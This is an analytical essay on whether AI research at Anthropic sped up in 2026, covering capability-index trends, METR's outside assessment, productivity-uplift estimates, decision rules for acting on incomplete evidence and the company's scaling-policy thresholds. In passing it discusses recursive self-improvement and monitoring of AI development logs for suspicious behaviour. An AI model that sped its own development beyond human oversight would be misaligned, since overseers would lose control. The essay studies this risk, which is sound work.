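The suite contains many tasks that a weaker model can do and many that it can't, so the results provide plenty of evidence about the model's 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. When a model fails only a few of the longest tasks, there is very little evidence, and one more success or failure can move the estimate by many hours. If a model completed every task, the best-fitting horizon would be infinite, because a longer horizon would always predict a higher chance of success and so fit the results better.

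The top of METR's interval is 6.5 times the bottom, a difference of 2.7 doublings. At the 131-day doubling time that METR found for models since 2023, that is almost a year of progress, so the measurement is too imprecise to confirm or refute a jump of five months. METR's result is consistent with Todd's earlier forecast of about 40 hours, based on Mythos Preview's AECI score. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* had used the steeper of Anthropic's slopes to forecast 87 hours. METR's interval excludes that figure, but its tasks were too short to measure such a long horizon properly.

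The AECI had a similar problem. Most of its benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so only a few hard ones determined the model's position at the top of the scale. A test that is too easy can hide a jump, as CyberGym did, or leave the size of the jump almost unknown. Running the same test again would not help in either case, so testers need harder tasks.

### The rival explanations

At the time, there were four main explanations for Mythos Preview's lead, and they made different predictions about later models:

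- Chance: the model did unusually well on the chosen benchmarks. Its successors should fall back towards the old line.
- Catching up: Anthropic had trailed other developers and closed the gap. Its later models should stay above the company's old line by about the same distance, while the trend for the whole field hardly changes.
- An unusually large training run: Anthropic used several years' worth of growth in computing power, or at least several months' worth, all at once. Later models should again stay above the line by about the same distance, until the company can afford another such increase.
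- A lasting change of pace: the distance from the old line should keep growing.

Todd, writing in the spring, thought that chance, catching up and a large training run were more plausible explanations than a lasting change. Anthropic charged about five times as much for Mythos Preview as for its other models, which suggested that the model was about five times larger. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* discusses a rough estimate of the computing power used to train it, which was close to the field's long-run trend. The training run may therefore have been unusually large only by Anthropic's standards.

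Todd also listed five things to watch over the next three months, which made it harder to explain the results away afterwards. One was whether Mythos Preview would reach a time horizon of about six hours at 80% reliability. This was a better measure than the 50% horizon because METR has tasks both shorter and longer than six hours. Naam puts the result at about four hours, which is less than Todd forecast but about four times Opus 4.6's horizon two months earlier. At a doubling time of 131 days, the horizon would have grown by 40% in those two months. The jump on METR's tasks was therefore real, or at least much too large to be explained by the suite having few very long tasks.

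One of Todd's questions was whether the next one or two big releases would also be above the trend. The answer depends on which releases count. Opus 4.8 was back on the old AECI line in May. Mythos 5 was well above it in June, but by about the same distance as Mythos Preview. Either a one-time jump or a lasting acceleration would put new models above the trend, so a better question would have been whether the gap was growing.

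The third was better evidence on uplift, meaning how much more researchers produce with AI than without it. Anthropic's staff had estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Anthropic's September system card quotes METR's suspicion that these estimates were too high, but METR gave no figure of its own. The last two were Anthropic's revenue and the price of computing. Revenue reached about $65 billion a year by September, but neither measure tracks the models' abilities closely enough to settle the question.

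### The models that followed

Mythos 5 was the first real test of the new slope. Anthropic released it on 9 June, 63 days after announcing Mythos Preview. If the jump had been a one-time event, the AECI should have risen by 2.3 to 2.7 points in that time, depending on which estimate of the old slope is right. If the new slope had held, it should have risen by 5 points at 28.8 points a year, or by almost 12 at 67.4. The June system card put Mythos 5 at 161.3 and the best version of Mythos Preview at 158.9, a rise of 2.4.

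The result is almost exactly what the old slope predicts. But the 95% confidence interval for Mythos 5 ran from 157.3 to 165.4, so a rise of 5 points was still possible, and the result clearly ruled out only the steepest of Anthropic's slopes.

In July Anthropic put Claude Opus 5 at 162.1. It was the first Opus model above the old trend, which suggested that the improvement had reached the cheaper Opus class. Anthropic saw no further change of slope but called the picture inconclusive. In September it put Mythos 5.1 at 162.0.

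A reader who lined up these published scores would think that progress had nearly stopped, with a gain of 0.7 points in three months. But Anthropic recalculates the whole index whenever it adds models and benchmarks, so scores from different system cards are not on quite the same scale. The September version gives a different impression:

| Model | Score when first published | Score in the September version |
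|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (June) | 161.3 | 159.5 |
| Opus 5 (July) | 162.1 | 160.7 |
| Mythos 5.1 (September) | 162.0 | 162.0 |

On a single scale, the gain from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 was 2.5 points. It would have been between 3 and 4 at the old slope and about 7 at 28.8 points a year. Including the earlier rise, the total gain in the five months after Mythos Preview was about 5 points, compared with about 6 at the old slope and 12 at the faster one. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview was a "one-time event" that moved the trend line up without making it steeper.

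Anthropic's other releases did not change that conclusion. In June, Claude Sonnet 5, a model from a smaller class, did not advance the company's capability frontier. Later in September, Anthropic judged Opus 5.5 equal to or slightly better than Mythos 5.1 at AI research, and still saw no sustained doubling in the pace of development that it could attribute to AI.

Chance is now a poor explanation, because several later models have stayed above the old line. The idea that Mythos Preview began a much steeper trend on this index is now a poor explanation too. Catching up and a large training run both remain plausible, and we can't use the AECI to tell which is right, because both would produce the same path for Anthropic's models.

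### Several estimates from one set of data

The later system cards are far from independent confirmations of the finding, because Anthropic trained the models, chose the benchmarks, ran most of the tests and calculated the index. It also decided which models belonged on the frontier line. In July it left Opus 5 out of the slope calculation because the model's score, though nominally the highest so far, was statistically indistinguishable from that of Mythos 5. But in September it described Opus 5 as its previous frontier.

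Anthropic also changed the number of benchmarks, using 11 for Opus 4.8, 67 for Mythos 5 when it came out, 40 for Opus 5 and 46 for Mythos 5.1. It has acknowledged since April that its choice of benchmarks is the greatest uncertainty in the index, because a different but equally reasonable set could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker.

The later estimates are fairly good evidence that the gap has stopped growing, but much weaker evidence that the original jump was as large as it seemed. Suppose the AECI gives too much weight to long coding tasks, and Mythos models are especially good at those. Every Mythos model would then score too high by roughly the same amount. On the chart, that error would look like a one-time jump followed by steady progress, which is the pattern Anthropic found. But a constant error cannot hide growth in the gap, so if the gap were still growing, the later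 estimates should show it.

The models rank differently on CoBench, another of Anthropic's own tests. Each model gets a copy of the company's code, logs and messages from a past date and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Mythos 5 scored somewhat worse than Mythos Preview on an early version. On a later version, Mythos 5.1 beat Mythos 5 but scored slightly below Opus 5. Anthropic suspects the lower score was partly because Mythos 5.1 ran shorter investigations, and staff found it somewhat more useful than Opus 5 in practice.

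METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1 was closer to a real replication, because METR ran its own tests. In a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, Mythos 5.1 did much better than Opus 5 and the public version of Mythos 5. METR thought this result was consistent with an above-trend gain in some research skills, but also that Anthropic might have trained the model on similar tasks. The model remained below expert level on two tests that needed more judgment, one of open-ended research and one of conceptual arguments. The assessment was still only partly independent, because METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks.

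### Whether other developers show the same bend

A change in the pace of AI as a whole should appear in more than one company's models. The faster trend that began in 2024 passes this test reasonably well, because Epoch AI found it in data that included the main releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

The spring 2026 bend in the trend repeats less clearly. On public benchmarks, GPT-5.5 was about as good as Mythos Preview at many tasks. It scored 82.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a varied set of computer tasks, compared with 82% for Mythos Preview. A second developer had therefore reached a similar level within weeks, but the trend across all developers showed no matching break, and Mythos Preview was only a month or two ahead of it. This is what one would expect if Anthropic had mostly been catching up. Hacking is the exception, since both models were ahead of Epoch AI's trend there,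 Mythos Preview by more.

The September conclusion that the jump was a one-time event may also have come too early. In November METR, which had seen Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. A one-time gain equal to five months of progress would raise the average pace over a year by only about 40%.

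## Finding the cause of an acceleration

If METR is right, Anthropic recently made about two years' progress in one year. The forecast for the following years depends on the cause. Suppose a company's capability index normally rises 15 points a year, but last year it rose 30.

The cause may have been one very large training run, using computing power that the company would normally have reached a year later. Such a run only brings progress forward, and the company can't repeat it until its budget catches up. The index therefore returns to its old trend, gaining just 15 points over the next two years. If the cause was instead a lasting improvement in how the company does research, the index keeps rising by 30 points a year and gains 60 over the same period.

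AI that speeds up AI research could produce a much larger gain, because each better model speeds up work on the next. If the rate of progress doubled again in each of the next two years, the index would gain 180 points. One year of data is therefore compatible with forecasts that differ by a factor of twelve. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the extreme case, recursive self-improvement, as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously.

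AI help doesn't guarantee that progress will speed up. If AI lets a company do twice as much research each year as the year before, but the same gain also takes twice as much research each year, progress continues at a constant pace.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The closest outside look at these questions is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers, AI use and records of who contributed to which advances.

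Researchers estimated that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before it, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This fits their overall judgment that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, although they would not have been surprised by a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

Part of the evidence comes from unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR saw results for three that finished training between July and October. Anthropic's released models had looked like a one-time jump followed by the old rate of progress. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that explanation no longer fits once the unreleased models are included. Adding them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, the figure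 in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, to 1.9.

Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1, which would be almost no acceleration, to 2.9, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. When METR included models from other developers, it got 1.4. METR offers two explanations for this lower figure. The measurements may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, which would make the later speed-up look too large, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does.

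METR had not expected to find a large acceleration, because it thought diminishing returns and the importance of compute made one unlikely unless some other input to research had grown a great deal. Its conclusion is therefore a little more persuasive than the same conclusion from people who had predicted it.

### From faster progress to its cause

Training compute was the most obvious possible cause, but METR, which had Anthropic's figures for compute in many areas of training, was confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration. Compute could explain the acceleration only if its growth had sped up, because Anthropic had been using more of it every year and that growth was already part of the old rate of progress. If compute tripled every year both before and after October 2025, for example, it would have contributed equally to progress in both periods.

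This finding makes it unlikely that one oversized training run explains the whole year's acceleration. Todd had raised that possibility in the spring, when Mythos Preview was the only data point. The finding doesn't rule out that an unusually large run contributed to Mythos Preview. It also doesn't cover every use of compute, since researchers need chips for experiments too.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. The evidence is indirect, because nobody can observe Anthropic with the same people and chips but no AI assistants. With training compute set aside, something else had to be making research more productive, and METR found that interviews and staff surveys were consistent with AI use doubling the pace. But more staff, better data or a few unusually good ideas could also have helped.

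For a forecaster, the size of the acceleration is a more important uncertainty than AI's share of it. If progress runs at 1.9 times the old rate, which is the central estimate, and AI causes 80% of the increase, AI adds about 0.7 times the old rate. Without AI, progress would still be about 1.2 times as fast as before. With the same 80% share, AI adds 0.24 times the old rate if the true acceleration is 1.3, and 1.6 times if it is 3. Changing AI's share from 50% to 100% makes a smaller difference, raising its contribution from 0.45 to 0.9 on the central estimate.

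The share also seems to have changed. METR thought causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and that AI's contribution had since grown. The figure of 1.9 is therefore an average over a period when the causes were changing. If the other causes were one-time improvements, their effect will fade, while AI's contribution could keep rising.

METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, data or compute that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But it was not confident, because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

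### METR's doubts and Anthropic's redactions

METR gave three reasons why it might have overestimated the acceleration:

- it may have given too little weight to causes other than AI;
- the AECI concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to check;
- Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a normal rate afterwards look fast.

It might also have underestimated the acceleration. Some growth rates had recently risen further, more automation of research could speed up progress again, and the AECI had sometimes grown more slowly than the models' practical effects. Anthropic's benchmarks were becoming saturated. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions some disagreement within METR's team, although most who worked on the project accepted the estimate of about two.

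Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that it had relied on redacted evidence, but it acknowledged that the public would have to trust its judgment more than is ideal.

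Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, gave the company's reasons for the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster and so increase the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

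Both reasons are plausible, but they apply most strongly to evidence about causes. An account of how a company's models improved is more useful to a competitor than a benchmark score showing that they did. Outsiders therefore have better evidence that Anthropic sped up than of why it did. The redacted material might not have settled the cause, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

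The assessment was also less independent than an audit with full legal powers. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, and halfway through it dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between safety and capabilities. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the work. One METR team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also noted that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions.

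METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), released the same day, concluded that the company's public August report had understated the acceleration. This is some evidence that METR did not simply tell Anthropic what it wanted to hear.

### What staff say about their own speed

Anthropic's employees report much larger effects than METR does. In March 2026 the median employee in a company survey estimated that AI made them four times as productive. By October, users of the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

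The October figure came from informal Slack polls. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered them very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and individual uplift is not the same as a company-wide speedup. In an earlier review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had also criticised a staff survey for its small sample and its coarse, poorly framed questions.

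Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, was also sceptical of the earlier number. Its *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives low-confidence guesses that AI was speeding up Anthropic's labour by a factor of about 1.55 overall, and about 1.75 for research engineering alone.

People can overestimate their uplift from AI without lying or miscalculating, because AI changes which tasks they do. Suppose an engineer spends four days a week on ordinary work, at 1.5 times the old speed. On the fifth day, AI writes dashboards and other extras that would have taken 20 days by hand. Without AI, the whole week's work would have taken 26 days, so the uplift appears to be 26 divided by 5, or 5.2. But nobody would have spent 20 days on those extras. If each of those 20 days is worth only 5% of a day of ordinary work, the extras add the value of one ordinary day. The engineer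 has then produced seven ordinary days' worth of value in five days, an uplift of 1.4.

### What the randomised trials found

A more reliable way to measure uplift is to decide at random when people may use AI. METR did this in 2025 with 16 experienced developers who had worked for years on large open-source projects. IBM's Japanese-language article *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？* describes how the developers listed real tasks from their projects and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, most chose Cursor Pro, a coding tool, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

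The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and even after finishing, they believed it had made them 20% faster.

The trial is strong evidence against trusting people's impressions of their own speed, but weak evidence about AI's effect in late 2026. The models are now far better, and staff at an AI company have much more practice with them. The developers in the trial overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.5, which is too small an error to explain the Slack polls by itself. Dividing an uplift of 12 by that factor still leaves about eight, although the bias may be larger when AI changes the work more.

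In February 2026, METR (2026) reported new data on how AI speeds up developers. But according to a later METR research note, developers were by then so keen to use AI that a properly randomised repeat of the trial was no longer practical.

This reluctance affects the measurement as well as recruitment. Suppose AI halves the time a developer needs for half of all tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If the developer submits only the tasks AI doesn't speed up, to avoid the risk of having to do the others by hand, the trial will find no effect, although AI is saving a quarter of the developer's total time. A trial with many missing tasks could therefore find a small effect when the true effect is large.

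METR also surveyed a wider group of 349 technical workers. Their median estimates, summarised in METR's *Featured Research*, were that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR doubts that the true effect was so large. Even these estimates are far below 12, perhaps partly because METR asked about value and the models were older.

### Eight times as much code

Counting code measures output without relying on people's sense of how fast they work. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors added eight times as much code per day to the company's software as they had from 2021 to 2024. This doesn't necessarily mean research sped up eightfold, since researchers also think, design experiments, interpret results and talk to colleagues.

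Kwa (2026), the METR researcher who was the first author of the time-horizon paper, tried to work out what eight times as much code implies. The simplest version of the calculation uses a standard economic formula:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time researchers spent on coding before AI. If β is one half and the amount of other work hasn't changed, eight times as much code multiplies research output by √8, or 2.83. The square root reflects diminishing returns. Extra code lets a researcher run more variations of an experiment, but each one adds less if nobody has more time to think about the results.

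The formula assumes a particular answer to how easily code can replace other work. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. A low value means that the two are like left and right shoes, where more of one is of little use without the other, and a high value means that one can stand in for the other. Kwa varied it and found that the answer hardly changed:

| Elasticity | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
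|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

Researchers can choose how to spend their time. If code is of little use without other work, they will spend less time coding and more time on that other work. They could then produce eight times as much code only if AI had made each hour of coding enormously more productive. If code can easily replace other work, they will spend most of their time coding, so a much smaller speed-up per hour is enough to explain the eightfold increase. The larger speed-up per hour in the first case therefore nearly offsets the lower usefulness of code on its own.

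The calculation is less robust to doubts about the code itself. In the 2025 trial, developers wrote more lines when they could use AI. Kwa's rough central estimate, based on only ten developers, was 1.83 times as many, with an interval from 1.22 to 2.57. If AI inflates Anthropic's line count by the same factor, the real increase is 4.4-fold and the uplift is √4.4, or about 2.1. If AI also helps less with the most important code, the uplift falls to between 1.84 and 2.08.

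Some of the code may also be of little use, like the engineer's dashboards. Passing automatic tests doesn't guarantee quality. One study listed in METR's *Notes* found that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written solutions that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified.

Kwa's formula could also underestimate the uplift, because it leaves out AI's help with anything except code. If AI made the other work 1.3 times as productive, the formula's result would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Kwa settled on an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, but others at METR disagreed with the assumptions and the conclusion. These estimates suggest that eight times as much code is very unlikely to mean eight times as much research, though it would be surprising if it meant no more research.

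### From faster researchers to faster progress

Even researchers who really are 2.83 times as productive will not make AI progress 2.83 times as fast, because they need compute to test their ideas. If a team thinks of three times as many experiments but has the same number of chips, most of the new experiments have to wait. Choosing better experiments or writing more efficient code only partly makes up for the shortage of compute.

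Kwa uses a formula suggested by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research:

overall speed-up = labour uplift^0.55 × increase in compute^0.45

Holding compute constant sets the second term to 1, which isolates the effect of AI assistance. A labour uplift of 2.83 then multiplies the pace of progress by 2.83^0.55, or 1.77. Doubling the pace through AI assistance alone would take a labour uplift of about 3.5.

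The exponents are informed guesses. The same uplift would speed up progress by a factor of 1.5 if labour's exponent were 0.4, and by a factor of 2.1 if it were 0.7. Kwa's calculation also assumes that compute matters mainly through a fixed exponent, but a company short of chips might benefit less from extra labour than one with chips to spare.

The formula implies that a true uplift of 12 would have sped up progress by a factor of 3.9 even without more compute. That is above the range METR thought plausible, so the staff estimates from the Slack polls are probably much too high. The March estimate of four would have implied a factor of 2.1, but Anthropic said at the time that AI's effect was well short of doubling the pace of the company's progress.

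We can also work backwards from METR's estimates. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and would have been about 1.2 times as fast without AI, then AI multiplies the pace by about 1.6. Under the formula, this implies a labour uplift of about 2.4, close to Kwa's 2.5. The agreement is encouraging because one figure comes mostly from benchmark scores and the other from counts of code. But it isn't proof, because other reasonable exponents would have made the figures disagree, and Kwa's describes an earlier quarter.

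Growth in compute adds to the effect of AI help. According to Kwa, compute is tripling every year, so a company could increase its effective research input by 64% a year (3^0.45 ≈ 1.64) even if its AI assistants stopped improving. That doesn't contradict METR's finding about training compute, because growth at a steady rate can sustain progress without explaining why it got faster.

### Assisted research and autonomous research

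When AI agents tried to answer the questions behind two unpublished papers, the original authors rejected both results. Two projects are a small sample, but these failures may be evidence that AI is not about to take over research, since one might expect models at that point to be good at completing whole projects by themselves.

METR heard at Anthropic that AI was speeding up research there mainly by assisting people, which supports the same conclusion. AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw early signs that this might change.

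AI that does research poorly on its own can still speed up researchers a lot, because they can catch its mistakes. Suppose a project has ten steps that each take a researcher ten hours by hand. With AI, the researcher spends two hours on each step giving instructions and checking the result, and does the step by hand if the AI has failed. Working alone, the AI has to get all ten steps right, because nobody corrects its errors.

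| AI's success rate on each step | Speed-up with a researcher checking | Chance that the AI succeeds alone |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.7 times | 0.6% |
| 80% | 2.5 times | 11% |
| 95% | 4 times | 60% |

At 80%, the researcher averages four hours per step instead of ten, while the AI alone fails at almost nine projects in ten. Both figures are optimistic, because they assume that the researcher notices every failure and that one mistake doesn't make another more likely. The example also leaves out choosing the project, where good judgment matters most.

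An estimate of uplift can't be extrapolated directly into a date for recursive self-improvement, because a company could double its pace with assistants that still need a person at every important decision. Thezvi suggests that, on a naive extrapolation, fully autonomous AI development could be less than a year away, but METR's acceleration estimate alone doesn't support such a date.

But poor results on autonomous tests are not very reassuring either. In the table, raising the success rate from 80% to 95% increases the speed-up by only 60%, while the chance of completing the project alone rises more than fivefold. Autonomy can look weak for a long time and then improve quickly. Records of how often researchers have to correct or redo the AI's work would give earlier warning than tests of whether it can complete a whole project.

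## When to act before the evidence is complete

If AI's ability to work alone can improve that suddenly, a company or government that waits for proof may have little time left to prepare. It is reasonable to want 95% confidence before announcing whether the pace has changed, but the decision to prepare also depends on how much preparing would cost and how much harm being unprepared could do. Preparing can therefore make sense while a change is still unlikely, just as it makes sense to buy fire insurance without expecting a fire.

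### The decision rule

Let p be the probability that the pace has changed. F is the cost of a false alarm, which is the cost of acting when nothing has changed. M is the cost of a miss, which is the harm that acting would have prevented if the pace has changed. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × F, and the expected cost of not acting is p × M. Acting is therefore better when:

p × M > (1 − p) × F, which is the same as p > F / (F + M)

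If a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, acting is justified when the probability that the claim is true is above 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Suppose a false alarm costs $1 million and a miss costs $9 million. At a probability of 14%, not acting has an expected cost of $1.26 million, compared with $0.86 million for acting. At 5%, the figures are $0.45 million and $0.95 million, so not acting is better.

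M includes only the harm that the action would prevent. If the precaution would prevent a third of that $9 million loss, M falls to $3 million and the threshold rises to 25%. It is also usually possible to act later. If the decision can wait three months, M is only the extra harm from waiting, and when that is small it makes sense to wait for better data. M is large when detection delay is long and harm builds up quickly.

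The rule also applies to a slowdown. A company about to borrow money for a data centre may lose nine times as much by missing a slowdown as by postponing construction needlessly. A 10% chance of a slowdown would then justify postponing, even though the company should still tell its investors that progress will probably continue.

### Wald's sequential test

The decision rule gives an answer for today's probability, but no point at which to stop investigating. The statistician Abraham Wald worked on that problem during the Second World War, when the US military wanted to inspect supplies without testing more of them than necessary. His sequential test compares two exact claims. The analyst multiplies together the likelihood ratios of the observations as they arrive, and stops when the product passes one of two limits:

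upper limit = (1 − β) / α

lower limit = β / (1 − α)

α is the chance of a false alarm that the analyst will tolerate, and β is the tolerable chance of a miss. If α is 5% and β is 10%, the limits are 18 and about 0.11. Above 18 the analyst concludes that the pace has changed, and below 0.11 that it hasn't. Anywhere in between, the analyst waits for another observation.

This example uses the invented index again, with a new model every two months and a scatter of 3 points. The two claims are that the index is still rising by 15 points a year and that it is now rising by 30. The table shows the product if every model's score falls exactly on one of the two trends.

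| Releases | Models follow the faster trend | Models follow the old trend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 5.7 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 129 | 0.008 |

The test ends at the third release in both cases. Real models would scatter around the trend, so the test would sometimes end earlier or later. The lower limit is as useful as the upper one, because it commits people who suspect an acceleration to dropping the idea if the evidence goes against them. Indicators listed in advance, like Todd's five for Mythos Preview, serve the same purpose less formally.

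The decision rule can also use the product of the likelihood ratios. If the starting estimate is 3%, a combined ratio of 3.6 is enough to reach 10%, and two releases provide it. Reaching 95% takes a ratio of more than 600, which requires a fourth release. The same series of releases could therefore justify a precaution after four months and a confident public claim after eight.

Wald's test works less well when neither claim is right. If the index is really rising by 22.5 points a year, the evidence favours neither claim on average, and the product passes one limit or the other by chance. Correlated errors also make the product grow or shrink faster than it should. An analyst should therefore set an end date for the test as well as the two limits, and be ready to report that the rate was somewhere between the two claims.

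### Graduated response

When some possible actions cost much more than others, they need different thresholds of evidence. Ansoff's graduated response matches the size of each step to how much the firm knows. A manager who only senses a threat can watch more closely and find out how exposed the firm is. Once managers know where the threat comes from, they can make the firm more flexible, for example by avoiding long contracts. Direct action usually has to wait until the nature and timing of the threat are clearer.

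The decision rule makes this more precise because each step has its own F and M. The example below uses invented costs for a company that suspects AI is speeding up its research.

| Step | Cost if needless | Harm avoided if the change is real | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record how often researchers correct AI's work | 1 | 49 | 2% |
| Strengthen security and book outside reviewers | 10 | 90 | 10% |
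| Stop training new models for six months | 150 | 150 | 50% |

Steps that take few resources should therefore begin while the signal is still vague. Some of them, like the records in the first row, also produce the evidence needed to judge the steps that take more. A step that is easy to undo has a lower F because the company can reverse it if the alarm turns out to be false.

Low thresholds produce many false alarms. If a company acts at a probability of exactly 10%, and its estimates are accurate, nine out of ten of those actions will be unnecessary. With these costs, that is acceptable because nine needless precautions cost no more than one miss. A low threshold is harder to justify when false alarms make people ignore the next warning, so F should include that loss. If each false alarm does another $0.5 million of damage in this way, the threshold rises from 10% to about 14%. Quiet steps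 such as keeping better records avoid most of this damage, because nobody has to announce an emergency.

The objection that a large enough M justifies anything is harder to answer. If a miss does a million times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is one in a million, and nobody can estimate such a small probability. Part of the answer is that drastic steps can do great harm too. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This argument suits a company that wants to carry on, but the harm it describes is real and has to be included in F.

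### What Anthropic counts as dramatic acceleration

The policy, in the version that took effect in July 2026, sets a threshold for automated AI research that Anthropic can cross in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has several parts:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" double the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities.
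- The comparison is with both the rate it would expect without significant AI help and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or compute.
- If the trend continued, even greater acceleration would have to seem likely.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, compute triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, which together are equivalent to a ninefold increase in compute. At double the rate, the increase in one year would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

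Automation only has to be a plausible cause of the change in pace, which is sensible because proving the cause could take years. The baseline is more demanding. METR's estimated ratio of 1.9 compares Anthropic's pace with its average before October 2025, and the ratio would be lower against the fastest stretch of that period.

Crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Since February 2026, the policy has separated Anthropic's own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. Its plans at this threshold include doing ambitious security research, logging all critical AI development and using AI to search the logs for suspicious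 behaviour, and having at least one outside expert review its reports. It also promises to delay development as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model.

These plans are much less burdensome than a pause, so by the decision rule a fairly low probability of dramatic acceleration is enough to justify them. But the policy doesn't define how probable a doubling must be before Anthropic "expects" it. If the word means "more likely than not", the threshold is 50%, which makes sense only if a false alarm does as much harm as a miss.

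### METR's reviews of the risk reports

Anthropic also publishes regular risk reports. In February 2026 it argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would cause a catastrophe by automating research. Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the relevant tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

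The lowest answer available in the survey was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people who each thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answers as sixteen who thought it was one in a thousand. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* points out that the true figure could have been anywhere from zero to 50%. The survey therefore couldn't show whether the risk was above or below a 10% threshold.

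Five employees initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic asked those five what they had meant, but did not follow up with people whose answers implied low risk. One of the five never directly answered the question, yet Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in these follow-ups, although it read only summaries of them. It also criticised the wording, because the survey's introduction described it as a way of "ruling out or in" a higher risk level, and the key table referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

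More broadly, METR criticized Anthropic for trying to rule out only full automation, even though AI could speed up progress enormously while people still chose the direction of research. METR recommended offering an answer such as "less than 1%" and tracking earlier indicators, such as algorithmic efficiency and spending on research.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons. Its own tests showed that the model couldn't automate research, and after months of public use, nobody had reported the model doing so. The conclusion was therefore probably right, even though Anthropic's evidence did not establish it.

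The blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic kept its rating for this risk at "low" but with less confidence, because its best task-based tests had saturated. Publicly, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) contrasts this with the private version of the report, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two.

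METR used the private report's figures to calculate a factor of 1.97 for one leading indicator. If that estimate had a standard error of 0.3 (an invented but modest figure), there would be a 46% chance that the true value was above two. "Less than two" describes the estimate accurately, but is useless to someone who would want to act at a 10% chance. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, and thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

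### Meeting the threshold on expectation

Anthropic's position then changed quickly. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the documents for the company's stock market listing. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before, and that it might "imminently" meet its threshold. On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

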